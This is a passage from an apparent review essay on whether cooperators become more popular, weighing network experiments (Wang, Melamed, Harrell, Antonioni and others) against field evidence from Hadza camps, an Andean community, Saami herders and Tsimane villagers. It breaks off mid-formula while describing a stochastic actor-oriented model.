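Wang and colleagues report the average degree of the whole group in each round, but not separately for cooperators and defectors. None of the supplementary figures and tables they describe in the article gives this breakdown either. Their experiment therefore provides good evidence of assortment but little direct evidence about popularity.

In this experiment, we can't infer how many ties cooperators and defectors had from whom they had them with. Defectors who proposed and accepted ties among themselves raised their degree without any cooperator's approval, so they could in principle have had as many ties as cooperators, but with different people. In Seoul, where Sohn and colleagues did compare the two groups' numbers of ties, cooperators had more.

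Cooperators cannot have had a higher degree than defectors in the complete networks. A gap could have opened later, when players started cutting ties, or in the games with one change per round, where the network filled more slowly. Those groups would have needed nine rounds to complete their networks even if every player used every change on a successful proposal.

The published rates are also not enough to calculate the cross-tie ratio. Cuts made up 10% of changes, but that percentage depends on how many proposals people were making as well as on how likely a given tie to a defector was to end. The 40% acceptance rate means little without the corresponding rate for proposals from cooperators, which the article does not give.

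Even reporting degree separately for cooperators and defectors could mislead if researchers classified players by their latest move, as Shirado and colleagues did when counting offers. If Mason and colleagues are right about experienced players, many players who defected late still had the ties they had won by cooperating. Researchers would need to compare the ties that players gained and lost in each round with what others could see of their behaviour at the time.

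## What people know when they choose partners

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, players could look up the recent choices of everyone in their group before proposing a tie. Elsewhere, people often know how their current partners behave but little about strangers. This helps them decide which partners to keep more than it helps them decide which strangers to approach or accept. If people knew only about their current partners, cooperators could keep their ties longer without receiving more offers.

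### Cooperation without knowledge of strangers

In *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018) varied what players knew about strangers and whether players could change their ties. They report a total n of 2,675. According to a press release about the study, *Want people to work together?* (Crane, 2018), 810 people took part and some played several games, so 2,675 is probably the number of places in games rather than the number of people.

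Groups of about 25 players, each starting with about four ties, played 16 rounds of the donation game with the usual payoffs of 50 and 100. Some networks were random and others were clustered. In the changing networks, players could cut a tie after each round, propose a new one, and then accept or refuse other players' proposals. Depending on the condition, they either knew nothing about possible new partners or had information about how cooperative those people had been.

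Melamed, Harrell and Simpson found that reputations affected whom players chose as partners, but that cooperation levels depended only on whether ties could change. When players could change ties every round, nearly everyone was cooperating after two or three rounds, with or without information about strangers.

Both findings can be true because players can leave a defector without knowing anything about strangers. If most people already cooperate to avoid losing partners, information about strangers can do little more to raise cooperation. In the donation game, a stranger who cooperates with probability x is worth 100x − 50 points a round to a cooperator, and a certain cooperator is worth 50. When 65% of people cooperate, choosing a known cooperator over a random stranger gains 35 points a round, but when 95% cooperate it gains only 5. Players may still prefer the person with the better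 record, since they lose nothing by doing so. Reputation can then affect who gets offers while hardly changing how many people cooperate.

Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2018), in *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks*, object that players in the condition "without reputation" still had information about reputation, because they saw each current partner's last move both before choosing their own and before cutting a tie. An earlier laboratory experiment by Cuesta and others, *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* (2015), included a treatment in which players knew nothing about anyone's actions. Cooperation declined rapidly in that treatment.

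The disagreement is partly about what "reputation" means. Cuesta and colleagues count a partner's last move as reputation, while Melamed, Harrell and Simpson use the word for what people know about possible new partners. Takács and colleagues' review defines it as "(shared) information about the qualities and attributes of an individual", and the brackets leave it unclear whether the information must be shared. The results fit together well. Players need to be able to recognise defectors among their current partners, but they don't need to know who defects among strangers.

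Players who know nothing about strangers can't favour the cooperators among them. High cooperation in a changing network is therefore not evidence that anyone sought cooperators out.

### Extra ties from random partners

An earlier experiment by the same three researchers also withheld information about strangers, and it shows how cooperators can gain ties anyway. In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) gave 1,174 people a nine-item questionnaire that measures how much they care about other people's outcomes as well as their own. They classified 592 people as prosocial and 475 as egoistic. An average of 26 days later, 360 people played in groups of 12 made up of only prosocials, only egoists, or half of each. Every group played 12 rounds on a fixed network and 12 on a changing one, in random order. The payoffs were the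 same as in most of Wang and colleagues' games, but players chose separately for each partner.

Each player started with three ties. On the changing network, a player could drop one partner after each round and received a random replacement, always someone they had not played with before. The person they dropped received no replacement. The estimated chance of dropping a partner was 15% if the partner had cooperated and 41% if the partner had defected. (These figures come from a model that compares the partners a player could have dropped, so they may not be the rates at which ties broke per round.)

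By the end of the game in the mixed groups, prosocials had gained an average of 0.48 ties and egoists had lost 0.36. Prosocials then had about 3.5 ties, a third more than the egoists' 2.6. In Shirado and colleagues' experiment the gap was only about 8%, but defectors there could restore lost ties, and the figure is based on each player's latest move.

The prosocials had these extra ties mainly because others dropped them less often. Nobody chose them, since new partners were drawn at random from both types. Cooperators can therefore become more popular merely because people leave defectors. The ban on reunions may also have helped the prosocials slightly, since players whose ties last meet fewer of the other eleven and so remain eligible for more draws.

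Melamed and colleagues' estimates don't fully support their conclusion that changing networks promote cooperation only among prosocials. Being able to change ties multiplied prosocials' odds of cooperating by about 2.7. For egoists, the estimates were 1.9 in groups of only egoists and 1.8 in mixed groups. These were too imprecise to distinguish from no effect, but they are not far below 2.7, and the article reports no direct test of whether the effect differed between the two types.

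They also report that prosocials' relationships lasted almost one round longer than egoists', and that this difference disappears once they account for how often a player cooperated with the partner. Each act of cooperation was associated with another 0.91 rounds. This is limited evidence that cooperation prolonged relationships, because longer relationships also offer more occasions to cooperate. A player who cooperates in every round adds one act per round, whatever made the relationship last. The difference in drop rates is better evidence that players' behavior mattered.

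### Observed trust and simulated ties

*Trust and partner selection in social networks* (Bravo, Squazzoni and Boero, 2012) reports a far stronger link between good conduct and number of ties, with correlations of up to 0.93, but the ties were simulated on a computer.

In the experiment behind the simulation, 108 Italian students played ten rounds of an investment game, each time with a new random partner. An investor decided how much of 10 units to send, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the other player (the trustee) decided how much to return. Investors sent 3.48 units on average and trustees returned 2.79. From each student's moves, Bravo and colleagues estimated how much that student tended to invest, how they reacted to the previous result, and what share they returned. Students who were readier to invest also returned a larger share (r = 0.44). The experiment recorded real behaviour,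 but it did not let students choose their partners, and it did not measure anyone's degree.

Bravo and colleagues then gave 104 simulated agents the students' estimated tendencies and let them form networks. They could not learn from the experiment how people make or break ties, so they assumed plausible rules. An investor was satisfied if the return was at least as high as the previous one. Taken literally, this rule would leave an investor satisfied with no return if the previous return was also zero. A tie could break if either partner was dissatisfied.

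They also tried two rules for replacing broken ties. Under one, an agent received a random new partner only after losing every tie. Under the other, one of the two former partners always started a new tie, so the number of ties stayed the same but some agents could end up with none. The table shows the results for simulations that began with random pairs.

| | Isolated agents receive a new partner | Total number of ties stays the same |
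|---|---|---|
| Correlation between share returned and number of ties, late in the simulation | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Correlation between share returned and earnings, rounds 21–30 | −0.66 | 0.95 |
| Average amount returned, rounds 21–30 | 2.96 | 5.58 |

Trustworthy agents had more ties under both rules, but they earned more only under the second. Isolation probably explains the difference. If every isolated agent receives a new partner, untrustworthy agents always have someone to exploit, but if agents can remain alone, those who return little lose the chance to trade. Whether trustworthy agents earned more therefore depended on a detail for which the experiment provided no evidence.

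### Partners whom nobody can drop

Some real-life ties are hard to cut, however the partner behaves. To see how this affects cooperation, Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, placed 334 students in 20 networks. The students in each network played under three arrangements in random order: all ties fixed, all ties changeable, and a random half fixed. They decided separately whether to cooperate with each partner, and could replace one changeable tie every three rounds. In half the networks, players looking for a new partner saw how often each candidate had cooperated.

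| Cooperation in the last three rounds | Candidates' records hidden | Candidates' records visible |
|---|---|---|
| All ties changeable | 92% | 98% |
| Half of the ties changeable | 86% | 90% |
| All ties fixed | 70% | 73% |

In the networks where players could drop some partners but not others, they cooperated 88.5% of the time with partners they could drop and 81.1% with partners they could not. Fear of losing a particular partner can't explain cooperation in a tie that neither person could cut.

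The benefit to fixed ties was no larger when candidates' records were visible, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that players treated their fixed partners well to impress future ones. Harrell and colleagues suggest that cooperation spilled over from one kind of tie to the other. Players cooperated more in the round after a chance to change ties, even with fixed partners. They also cooperated more with everyone just after somebody had dropped them, but this effect was only just significant (p = 0.04) and lasted only one round.

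So cooperation can remain high in a network where a defector keeps half of his ties whatever he does. The threat of losing the other half seems to be enough to sustain cooperation, at least over 12 rounds.

Visible records multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 1.8 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.8), whereas Melamed, Harrell and Simpson found no effect of reputation on cooperation. But the gap between playing with and without visible records was similar in all three arrangements, including the fixed networks, where players never chose a partner and so had no use for the records. Part of it may therefore come from chance differences between the groups, or from habits that players carried over from one arrangement to the next. The gap is also small compared with the effect of being able to change ties.

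A second conflict is harder to explain. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson report that when players could decide separately whether to cooperate with each partner, fixed networks produced as much cooperation as changing ones. Harrell and colleagues' players could also do this, but they cooperated about 70% of the time in fixed networks and more than 90% in fully changeable ones. Fehl and colleagues gave players the same choice and also found more cooperation when ties could change. Being able to punish one partner at a time may sometimes, but evidently not always, make up for being unable to leave.

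### When looking costs something

In *Know Thy Neighbor*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2014) varied the price of information about strangers. Each player began with four ties and, in each of 15 rounds, could cut one tie or ask for one random new partner, but not both. Players always knew how many of their current partners had cooperated and could choose to cut a tie with a defector. A new tie needed both people's agreement, and before deciding, each could pay to see what the other had done in that round. The price was 0, 4 or 8 points, where 4 was about half of what a cooperator gained from one round with another cooperator and 8 was nearly all of it.

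| | Free | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players cooperating in the last round | 80% | 55% | 35% |
| Ties per player at the end | about 6 | about 5 | under 4 |
| Share of possible partners whom cooperators checked | 95% | under 80% | about 60% |

When information was free, cooperators accepted other cooperators and, with rare exceptions, refused defectors. This is close to the extreme popularity rule. The cooperators in Wang and colleagues' study were much less strict, perhaps because a defector did them little harm in most of the games.

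Once checking cost points, defectors almost stopped doing it, since they had nothing to lose from any partner. Cooperators had more reason to continue, but whether checking was worthwhile depended on how long they expected the tie to last. Suppose a cooperator gains 50 points a round from another cooperator, loses 50 to a defector, and can spend 45 to check a stranger who is equally likely to be either. Checking loses 20 points on average if the tie would last one round, but gains 30 if it would last three and the stranger's behaviour would not change. Accepting the stranger unchecked gains nothing on average in either case.

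A cooperator who pays to check a partner also benefits other players, because defecting becomes less attractive when more players check first. Individuals have little reason to consider this benefit to others. Antonioni and colleagues argue that as cooperators checked less often, defection could go undetected and players had less incentive to cooperate.

At the middle price, some groups ended up with a dense network of cooperators, and others with many defectors and a few poorly connected cooperators. In the second kind of group, cooperators were the unpopular ones, although the rules and payoffs were identical. Small early differences could plausibly cause this split, since in the donation game a stranger is worth accepting only when more than half of all players cooperate. Antonioni and colleagues had only 12 runs across the three prices, with each group playing two of them, so we can't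 say how often each outcome would occur.

Antonioni and colleagues' results at the highest price look very different from those of Melamed, Harrell and Simpson, whose players nearly all cooperated in a condition where they knew nothing about strangers. Part of the reason may be how quickly players could replace a defector. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson's players could cut a tie and propose another in the same round, while Antonioni and colleagues' players needed at least two rounds. Cooperation in Antonioni and colleagues' groups also started just below 50%, so an unknown stranger was more likely to defect than to cooperate. Knowing nothing about strangers seems to do little harm when most of them cooperate and a bad partner is easy to replace.

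Unreliable information has a similar effect to expensive information. *Cooperation and punishment mechanisms in uncertain and dynamic social networks* (Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues) found that uncertainty about reputations made players more lenient when they proposed and cut ties, which made it harder for cooperative clusters to form and lowered cooperation. But *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior* (Capraro, Giardini and colleagues, 2016) found that in web experiments with ambiguous reputation scores, players still took a low score as a sign of untrustworthiness.

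### The generous or the rich

When players can see more than past cooperation, they may choose partners for other reasons. *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* (Melamed, Simpson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether wealth is one of them. The researchers recruited 1,080 people for 40 networks, in which each player gave between 0 and 50 units to every partner in each round. Every three rounds, players could cut one tie and propose another, which the other person had to approve. When looking for a new partner, they saw each candidate's wealth and how much that candidate's partners had just received.

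In half of the networks everyone started with 1,000 units, and in the other half the experimenters assigned unequal amounts at random. They also varied whether richer players made more useful partners. In the ordinary condition, a partner received twice what a player gave. In the "wealth productivity" condition, a gift of the same size was worth more if it came from a richer player.

Players preferred richer candidates even in the ordinary condition, where choosing a richer partner brought no direct benefit. Each one-unit increase on the statistical model's wealth scale multiplied a candidate's odds of being chosen by about 1.33 (95% interval 1.24 to 1.43). When rich partners were more productive, the multiplier rose to about 1.79, an increase much larger than chance alone would be likely to produce (coefficient 0.295, standard error 0.050).

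Candidates' generosity also influenced the choice of new partners. The article gives a coefficient for wealth but not for generosity, so it's unclear which mattered more. The experiment does show that cooperation isn't the only source of popularity, and that its importance differs between keeping a tie and forming one. Decisions to cut a tie depended mainly on whether the partner cooperated, but among equally cooperative partners, players were more likely to drop the richer one.

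Generosity and wealth are also hard to separate in the productive condition. If a rich player and a poor player each gave 30 units, the rich player's partners received more, and candidates' profiles showed generosity by what their partners had received. A player who looked only at that number would favour the rich even without caring about wealth. Melamed and colleagues cite earlier work in which recipients judged rich givers to be more cooperative than equally cooperative poor ones.

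About 15.5% of participants lost all their ties. The risk was highest where wealth was both unequal and productive, although the players who became isolated in that condition had cooperated more than isolated players elsewhere. Cooperating evidently did not guarantee a place in the network. Melamed and colleagues say that the poor are more likely to be excluded despite cooperating more, but their result compares experimental conditions and does not directly compare rich and poor players.

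The students in Wardil and Hauert's study, by contrast, mostly added ties to people who were worse off. The two results are compatible because these ties were one-way gifts, and people may give to the poor but still prefer the rich as business partners. The students could see how generous others were, but this had no significant effect on whom they started giving to. Among partners who gave to them in return, they more often stopped giving to those who were more generous than themselves. Most of these partners were also better off, so envy or a sense of fairness about earnings may have outweighed gratitude.

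Similarity is another competing reason for choosing a partner. Melamed, Munn and colleagues (2020), in *Homophily and segregation in cooperative networks*, found that people's preference for others like themselves drives which new ties they form. A cooperator from a small or disliked group could therefore remain unpopular outside it. Information about conduct may partly counteract this. An experiment with 1,073 Americans, *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members can prevent the emergence of political segregation in cooperative networks* (2023), suggests that networks need not split along political lines if people can see how others treat the opposing side.

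### Evidence across 62 papers

The experiments differ in rules, payoffs and information, so a meta-analysis could in principle show what holds in general. *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc, 2018) surveyed 62 papers on how groups form to play prisoner's dilemmas and similar games. It found that cooperators are highly sensitive to the presence of free-riders, however the groups form. Its meta-analysis found no difference in cooperation between studies in which players sorted themselves and studies in which they were sorted by something other than their own choices.

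This result is compatible with a strong effect of partner choice, because Guido and colleagues compared two ways of sorting people rather than comparing sorting with leaving groups unchanged. It does suggest that cooperation can benefit from grouping even when nobody has to attract partners. But their comparison concerns how much people cooperate, and average cooperation cannot show whether cooperators receive more offers or ties.

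## Cooperation and camp membership among the Hadza

Most of these experiments put strangers together for a short game. The Hadza of northern Tanzania, by contrast, live with the people they cooperate with, and they often change camps. About 1,000 people identify as Hadza, and 200 to 300 of them still get most of their food by hunting and gathering. Researchers have visited these foragers repeatedly since 2010. Some of their findings suggest that cooperators find each other, but others are evidence against partner choice.

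### Camps that people can leave

Smith's (2019) doctoral dissertation, *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation*, describes camps of about 30 adults and children, usually from a few unrelated families. A whole camp moves every four to eight weeks, mostly in search of food, and anyone can leave for another camp at any time. Moving is easy because people own little. When researchers returned after one to three years, a typical person was living with only about 22% of their former campmates.

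Men hunt and collect honey, while women gather tubers, berries and baobab fruit. People share much of this food across the camp, especially large game, although whoever brings it in can steer some to relatives. Some people cheat, for example by carrying meat into camp after dark or asking to hide a carcass under a researcher's vehicle. The Hadza have no formal way to punish this, and in economic games they rarely pay to punish anyone. Leaving is therefore one of the few things a person can do about a stingy neighbour. In principle, these conditions favour partner choice.

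### Honey, campmates and gifts

In *Social networks and cooperation in hunter-gatherers* (2012), Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues studied 205 Hadza adults in 17 camps in the summer of 2010. They measured cooperation with a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for a whole group. Each person received four sticks of honey, secretly decided how many to put into a common pot, and kept the rest. The researchers tripled the pot and divided it equally among all the players in the camp. In a camp of 12 players, a donor got back a quarter of a stick for each stick given, so a purely selfish person would have given nothing. Women gave 2.32 sticks on average and men 2.22.

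The researchers mapped ties in two ways. They asked each person, "With whom would you like to live after this camp ends?" and let them name up to ten people of their own sex, using photographs of 517 Hadza adults. They also gave each person three more sticks of honey, which they had to give anonymously to between one and three other adults in the camp. The two networks record wishes and gifts, but not who later lived with whom.

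Both networks showed assortment in giving. Each extra stick a person contributed was associated with 0.13 more sticks from each person they were tied to in the campmate network, and 0.21 more in the gift network. Donations were also more similar within camps, and differed more between camps, than when the researchers shuffled them at random.

But larger donors received no more nominations than other people and named no more people themselves. In the gift network they were named slightly less often, though this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other traits. The researchers could evidently detect popularity where it existed, since an extra 8.7 cm of height went with a 173% increase in the number of people who gave a person honey. Apicella and colleagues reject the idea that hunter-gatherers "unconditionally prefer to form ties with cooperators".

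People tended to name others who gave about as much as they did. If everyone had preferred cooperators, small donors would have named large donors too.

Apicella and colleagues leave open whether the assortment comes from influence or from cooperators choosing each other and leaving the rest to associate among themselves. This kind of exclusion doesn't fit the campmate network very well, because people could name others without their consent. A small donor could name ten large donors, though people may have named only those they thought would accept them.

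### The same people in later years

Researchers needed to observe the same people living with different campmates to separate choice from influence. In *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change*, Smith, Larroucau and colleagues (2018) combined the 2010 data with three more rounds of the honey game, played in 2013, 2014 and 2016. Their data covered 383 people from 56 camps, including 137 who had played in at least two of the years.

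Giving clustered by camp in each year, with 24 to 39% of the variation between camps and the rest between people in the same camp. These percentages overstate the clustering because small camps differ somewhat by chance, but each year's clustering was still stronger than random shuffling would normally produce.

If camps differ because generous people move in together, a person's generosity should last from one sample to the next, and people who gave similar amounts should be more likely to share a camp later. Smith and colleagues found neither. In 143 comparisons between successive samples, a person's earlier giving did not predict their later giving. Among about 21,000 pairs of people, being one stick closer in their giving changed the odds of later living together by about 1%, well within chance. Larger donors kept, if anything, slightly fewer of their campmates (p = 0.057), so cooperators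 were not more popular in the sense of having longer-lasting ties.

The average giving of a person's current campmates predicted how much that person gave. For each extra stick that campmates gave on average, a person gave about half a stick more. Smith and colleagues judge their findings inconsistent with models that assume stable cooperative and selfish types, "including partner choice models". They favour explanations in which people adapt to local norms or return the cooperation they receive.

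### Does giving follow the camp?

The evidence that individual giving did not persist is fairly strong. The estimated effect of giving one extra stick in the past was 0.00 sticks, with a standard error of 0.09, so the data are compatible with effects from about −0.18 to 0.18. If a lasting trait explained a quarter of the variation in single decisions, the estimate should have been around 0.25. A trait that strong is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a weaker one. People also weren't consistently more or less generous than their campmates, although such differences might have existed even if everyone adjusted to their current camp.

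The effect of the campmates' average is harder to interpret. If giving clusters by camp for any reason, the campmates' average will predict a person's giving. The comparison with past behaviour is also uneven, because the average combines several people's decisions and so contains less random noise than one person's single past decision.

Shared circumstances could make campmates behave alike without any of them copying the others. In 2013, 76 of the players also chose how many honey sticks to bet on a gamble with even odds, and their willingness to gamble clustered by camp about as strongly as giving did. Gamblers seem unlikely to seek each other out. Smith suggests that some camps may have been faring better than others on the days they played. After an adjustment for gambling, giving was still clustered by camp, but barely more than chance could explain. Differences between camps accounted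 for 28% of the variation, and random shuffling produced 26% or less in 95% of cases.

Smith and colleagues' combined results still count against choosing among stable types, as in models where each player's type is fixed, more than they count against partner choice in general. People who don't differ in any lasting way can't form lasting clusters of generous types, but they could sort themselves by differences that last only a few weeks. Hadza change camps about six times a year, according to *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* (Fedurek, Lehmann and colleagues, 2023). At that rate, they would have moved seven to seventeen times between samples. Somebody could have left a camp soon after its members became stingy and joined one where people were sharing, and Smith and colleagues would have seen no sign of it a year later.

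### Whom people say they want to live with

In 2016, Smith also asked people about each other directly. In 12 camps, 94 adults put photographs of their campmates in order of generosity, hard work, honesty and other qualities, and said whom they would most like to live with if they moved the next day. They ranked only the men on hunting. (Two people refused to rank anyone on honesty because, they said, everyone in their camp was a liar.)

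People barely agreed on who was generous. Smith estimates that in a camp of eight, the average correlation between two people's rankings was 0.03 for generosity and 0.23 for hunting. This disagreement makes it hard for anyone to be popular for generosity, because even if everybody wants generous campmates, they will choose different people. Their choices may still be sensible, since, as Smith points out, someone may be consistently generous to one campmate and selfish towards another.

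The table shows how strongly each quality was related to being a preferred campmate. The figures are Smith's estimates for the largest camp, where each person ranked 11 others. Each figure is the number of places, in a person's ranking of preferred campmates, between the campmate they ranked highest on a quality and the one they ranked lowest. Brackets show 90% intervals.

| | Men and women | Men only, with hunting included |
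|---|---|---|
| Generosity | 1.2 (0.1 to 2.3) | 1.6 (−0.3 to 3.0) |
| Hard work | 1.1 (0.0 to 2.5) | 0.8 (−1.0 to 2.6) |
| Honesty | 1.6 (0.5 to 2.6) | 0.8 (−1.1 to 2.3) |
| Hunting | not ranked | 2.4 (0.4 to 4.2) |

These preferences are weak, since the largest possible difference was ten places. Hunting seems to have mattered more than generosity, and Smith puts the probability of this at about 82%, but the intervals overlap a great deal. Part of the small effect of generosity may not be real, because the same person supplied both rankings and may have thought of the people they liked as generous.

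Being a preferred campmate was not associated with having more living children either. Smith concluded in the dissertation that partner choice does not maintain cooperation among the Hadza.

A year later, Smith and Apicella (2020) published this work as *Partner choice in human evolution*, adding data from 2019 for a total of 156 people in 17 camps. Generosity was more strongly related to being a preferred campmate in 2019 than in 2016, and it now mattered more than skill at finding food. They also report "anecdotal evidence" that the preference for generous campmates was stronger among people who had been to school, had a job or had lived in a village. They suggest that culture partly shapes what people look for in a partner.

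Smith and Apicella contrast these results with earlier reports that the Hadza do not prefer cooperators. But the earlier reports used donations in the honey game, and the new ones used people's opinions of each other, so the change of method could explain the contrast. The comparison between 2016 and 2019 is better because the researchers asked for rankings both times. However, if the 2016 data are the same as in the dissertation, only about five camps took part in 2019.

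Fewer animals to hunt could also have caused the shift. Fedurek and colleagues report that Hadza men often worried about dwindling game, and a skilled hunter is less useful where there is little to catch. A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that preferences depend on conditions. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, people often cared more about a partner's fairness than about their wealth, especially when the wealth was unstable.

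There is also some evidence from behaviour. In *Hadza hunter–gatherers with greater exposure to other cultures share more* (2022), 92 people ranked their campmates and then shared resources with them. Those with more outside contact gave more to the campmates they considered generous. With these givers, at least, a reputation for generosity seems to have brought benefits, although people who receive more gifts do not necessarily gain campmates.

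Among men, popularity is correlated with a reputation for hunting. Fedurek and colleagues asked people to name their three best friends in camp and the three best hunters, and the numbers of nominations men received on the two lists had a rank correlation of 0.51. People may befriend good hunters for their meat, or they may think more highly of a man's hunting because he is their friend.

### When people can't act on their preferences

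Hadza who want generous neighbours may be unable to live with them. *Approach to Resource Management and Physical Strength Predict Differences in Helping* reports that Hadza like to live near relatives, particularly the wife's. Husbands and wives may want different neighbours, and everyone needs food and water nearby. In Smith and colleagues' data, two people who had both lived away from the market area had 62% higher odds of later sharing a camp, after adjustment for other factors, so geography could easily outweigh a mild preference for generous people.

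The rankings may also understate how strong people's preferences are, because they cover only current campmates. If the people nobody wanted to live with have already left, those who remain will differ less from one another.

So the Hadza may prefer to live with generous people even though camp membership shows no sign of it. But if people rarely act on this preference, it matters less, because it gives stingy people little reason to change and can't bring cooperators together. Fedurek and colleagues cite Smith and Apicella as showing that preferences for generous people influence movement between camps, but Smith and Apicella measured whom people said they wanted to live with, not where they went.

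### What a secret game leaves out

The honey game may also be a poor measure of everyday generosity, because people made their decisions alone with a researcher in a vehicle. Smith told Spokane Public Radio's *Are people wired to be greedy or generous?* (2026) that researchers use anonymous games because people are otherwise "always concerned about reputation" and about whether others will reciprocate later. Such games are useful for finding out what people do when nobody is watching, but partner choice depends on what others can see.

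Private and public generosity seem to differ among the Hadza. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* describes another game, in which people received more or fewer tokens than a campmate and could then give some away or take some. Only 41% of those with more gave any away, and 30% took even more. Of those with fewer, 59% took from the other person. PsyPost's *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* reports the view that people share food largely because others demand a fair share. A man who shares meat whenever campmates ask may therefore be a good neighbour but still keep all his honey in a game where nobody can ask.

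The result from 2010 is therefore evidence that people who give more in secret are not more popular. It is much weaker evidence about the popularity of people whose campmates see them sharing. The lack of stability across years may also be specific to secret giving.

Some of the evidence against partner choice doesn't depend on the game, though. When Smith asked people to rank their campmates, they were judging everyday behaviour and still disagreed about who was generous. The donations also weren't just noise, because they clustered by camp in all four years.

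Partner choice could also be working without making some people much more popular than others. If everyone shares because campmates might otherwise leave, there will be few habitual defectors to avoid. Fear of exclusion may have kept Wang and colleagues' players cooperating in a similar way. Smith instead attributes the weak preference for generosity to strong norms that make everyone share, so that people pay more attention to who can produce food. Both explanations predict that people will share widely and care about hunting skill.

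The two explanations differ in what should happen to someone who stops sharing. If partner choice keeps people generous, campmates should move away from that person or refuse to let them join the next camp. If norms keep people generous without partner choice, the person may face complaints and demands but keep the same neighbours. To find out, researchers would have to follow camps from week to week as they split and re-form, but Smith and colleagues visited them years apart.

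## Helpers and their ties in villages, camps and herding groups

The Hadza gave their honey in secret, so nobody could choose campmates based on those gifts. In other small communities, researchers have recorded help that neighbours can see, such as joining communal work, sharing food or helping with the harvest. Helpers in some of these communities have more ties. But the researchers defined ties very differently, and some of their measures would make helpers look popular even if nobody preferred them.

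### Communal work in the Andes

In the highlands of southern Peru, 24 households jointly own herds and gardens. Households that skip the communal work still share in the benefits and face little or no punishment. Lyle and Smith (2014), in *The reputational and social network benefits of prosociality in an Andean community*, found that people who did more of this work had better reputations, and that household heads with better reputations had support from more households.

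*Collective Action, Reputation, and Social Support Networks* (Lyle 2013), a doctoral dissertation on the same community, gives the details. Lyle and several assistants attended every communal project for eight months, noted who came and for how long, and used records and interviews to reconstruct earlier contributions. Over about two years, households worked between 0 and 211 hours, with a median of 97. Near the end of the fieldwork, 32 adults named the people they considered hard-working, reliable, generous, respected and influential. The more hours a household had worked, the more often people named its head (r = 0.83).

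Lyle measured popularity by counting the households that helped a given household with planting and harvesting, advised it about animals or watched its herd. This count averaged 3.9 and ranged from 0 to 12. Reputation correlated strongly with the count (r = 0.76). Reputation still predicted it after Lyle controlled for illness, herd size per worker, years in the community and distance from other households (standardised coefficient 0.47, one-sided p = 0.002).

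The hours themselves also correlated with support, at 0.71. With only 24 households, the 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.87, but even the lower end would be a substantial correlation. The result is unusually direct evidence that cooperators have more ties, because hours of work for the whole community do not count as ties to anyone.

Lyle argues that the work earns a reputation, which then attracts support. Consistent with this, the coefficient for hours fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when Lyle put hours and reputation into the same model. However, the interval for the effect through reputation just included zero.

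The ties could also have made the communal work possible. Somebody has to watch people's animals while they attend a project, so a household with many helpers can attend more easily, and Lyle counted watching animals as a form of support. Attending may also bring help without improving anyone's reputation, because people sometimes recruit helpers just before or after communal projects.

Direct exchange is another possibility. Households that worked hard for the community may also have privately helped many neighbours, who then helped them back. About 68% of the support ties ran in both directions, and Lyle's model of support did not account for how many households each household helped. Lyle concludes that the hardest workers were more reliable at returning help, but the evidence is weak (rank correlation 0.30, one-sided p = 0.11).

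### When the tie is the help

Lyle could measure work separately from ties because the work was communal. More often, researchers ask people who has helped them and record each answer as a tie to the helper. The number of nominations a helper receives is just the number of people they helped, as with the outgoing gifts of Wardil and Hauert's students, so it can't show whether helping makes anyone popular.

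Counting the help that people receive avoids this problem, but has a milder one, which is that reciprocity alone can make helpers look popular. Suppose one villager helps eight neighbours and another helps two. If 60% of those neighbours help in return, the first villager will have about five helpers and the second about one, even though nobody else has favoured either of them. Helping does bring help in this case, but only from the people helped. A model in which strangers seek out cooperators assumes that helping also attracts people who were not helped.

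A study of Saami reindeer herders in northern Norway shows how hard it can be to separate cooperation from popularity. In *The narrow gap between norms and cooperative behaviour*, Thomas, Bårdsen and Næss (2018) asked herders who gave them advice, help or goods, and to whom they gave the same. This produced 26 usable networks, which named 60 herders. The study measured a person's reputation for cooperating by how many times others named them. Thirty herders then each divided 35 litres of petrol among other herders, anonymously and without keeping any.

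Herders whom more people had named received more gifts of petrol. Thomas and colleagues call the relationship weak, and they used no other predictor, so their analysis did not account for the groups herders work in, called siidas. After adjustment for kinship and gifts, the odds that one herder named another were about nine times as high within a siida as between siidas (95% interval 6.5 to 15). Only 30 people gave petrol, so a herder whose siida included many of them could receive both more nominations and more petrol than an equally helpful herder from another siida.

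Each kind of nomination network also shared about 45% of its links with the gift network, so the result may only mean that people give petrol to those they already work with. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred reputation from ties, and they recommend more concrete measures of it. They had tried asking herders to rate each other's influence, but this made people uncomfortable.

Reports of help can also be wrong. Every herder Thomas and colleagues interviewed said that all the herders they helped also helped them, but when the researchers compared the interviewees' accounts, only 71% of the links ran both ways.

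### The same men over eight years

Repeated surveys can help show whether the behaviour or the ties came first. Von Rueden, Redhead and colleagues (2019) used them to study the Tsimane, who live by farming, hunting and fishing in the Bolivian Amazon. In *The dynamics of men's cooperation and social status in a small-scale society*, they analysed surveys of the men in one village from 2009, 2014 and 2017. The analysis included an average of 68 men per survey, all of whom were present for at least two surveys.

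Each man listed the other men who had shared food with him or helped him hunt, fish or farm in the previous six months. About a third of the men also ranked photographs of the others by how respected and influential they were. The researchers combined these rankings into a ten-level measure of status. They therefore tested how status, rather than helpfulness, relates to ties.

They used a stochastic actor-oriented model, which treats the change between two surveys as a series of small steps. At each step, one man can add a name to his list of helpers, remove one or leave the list alone. Every possible list has a score f, and the probability that he chooses it is proportional to e^f. With the Tsimane estimates, the score is

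f = 1.52 × (helpers who also name him) + 0.59 × (helpers who are close kin) + 0.06 × (the helpers' combined status) + …

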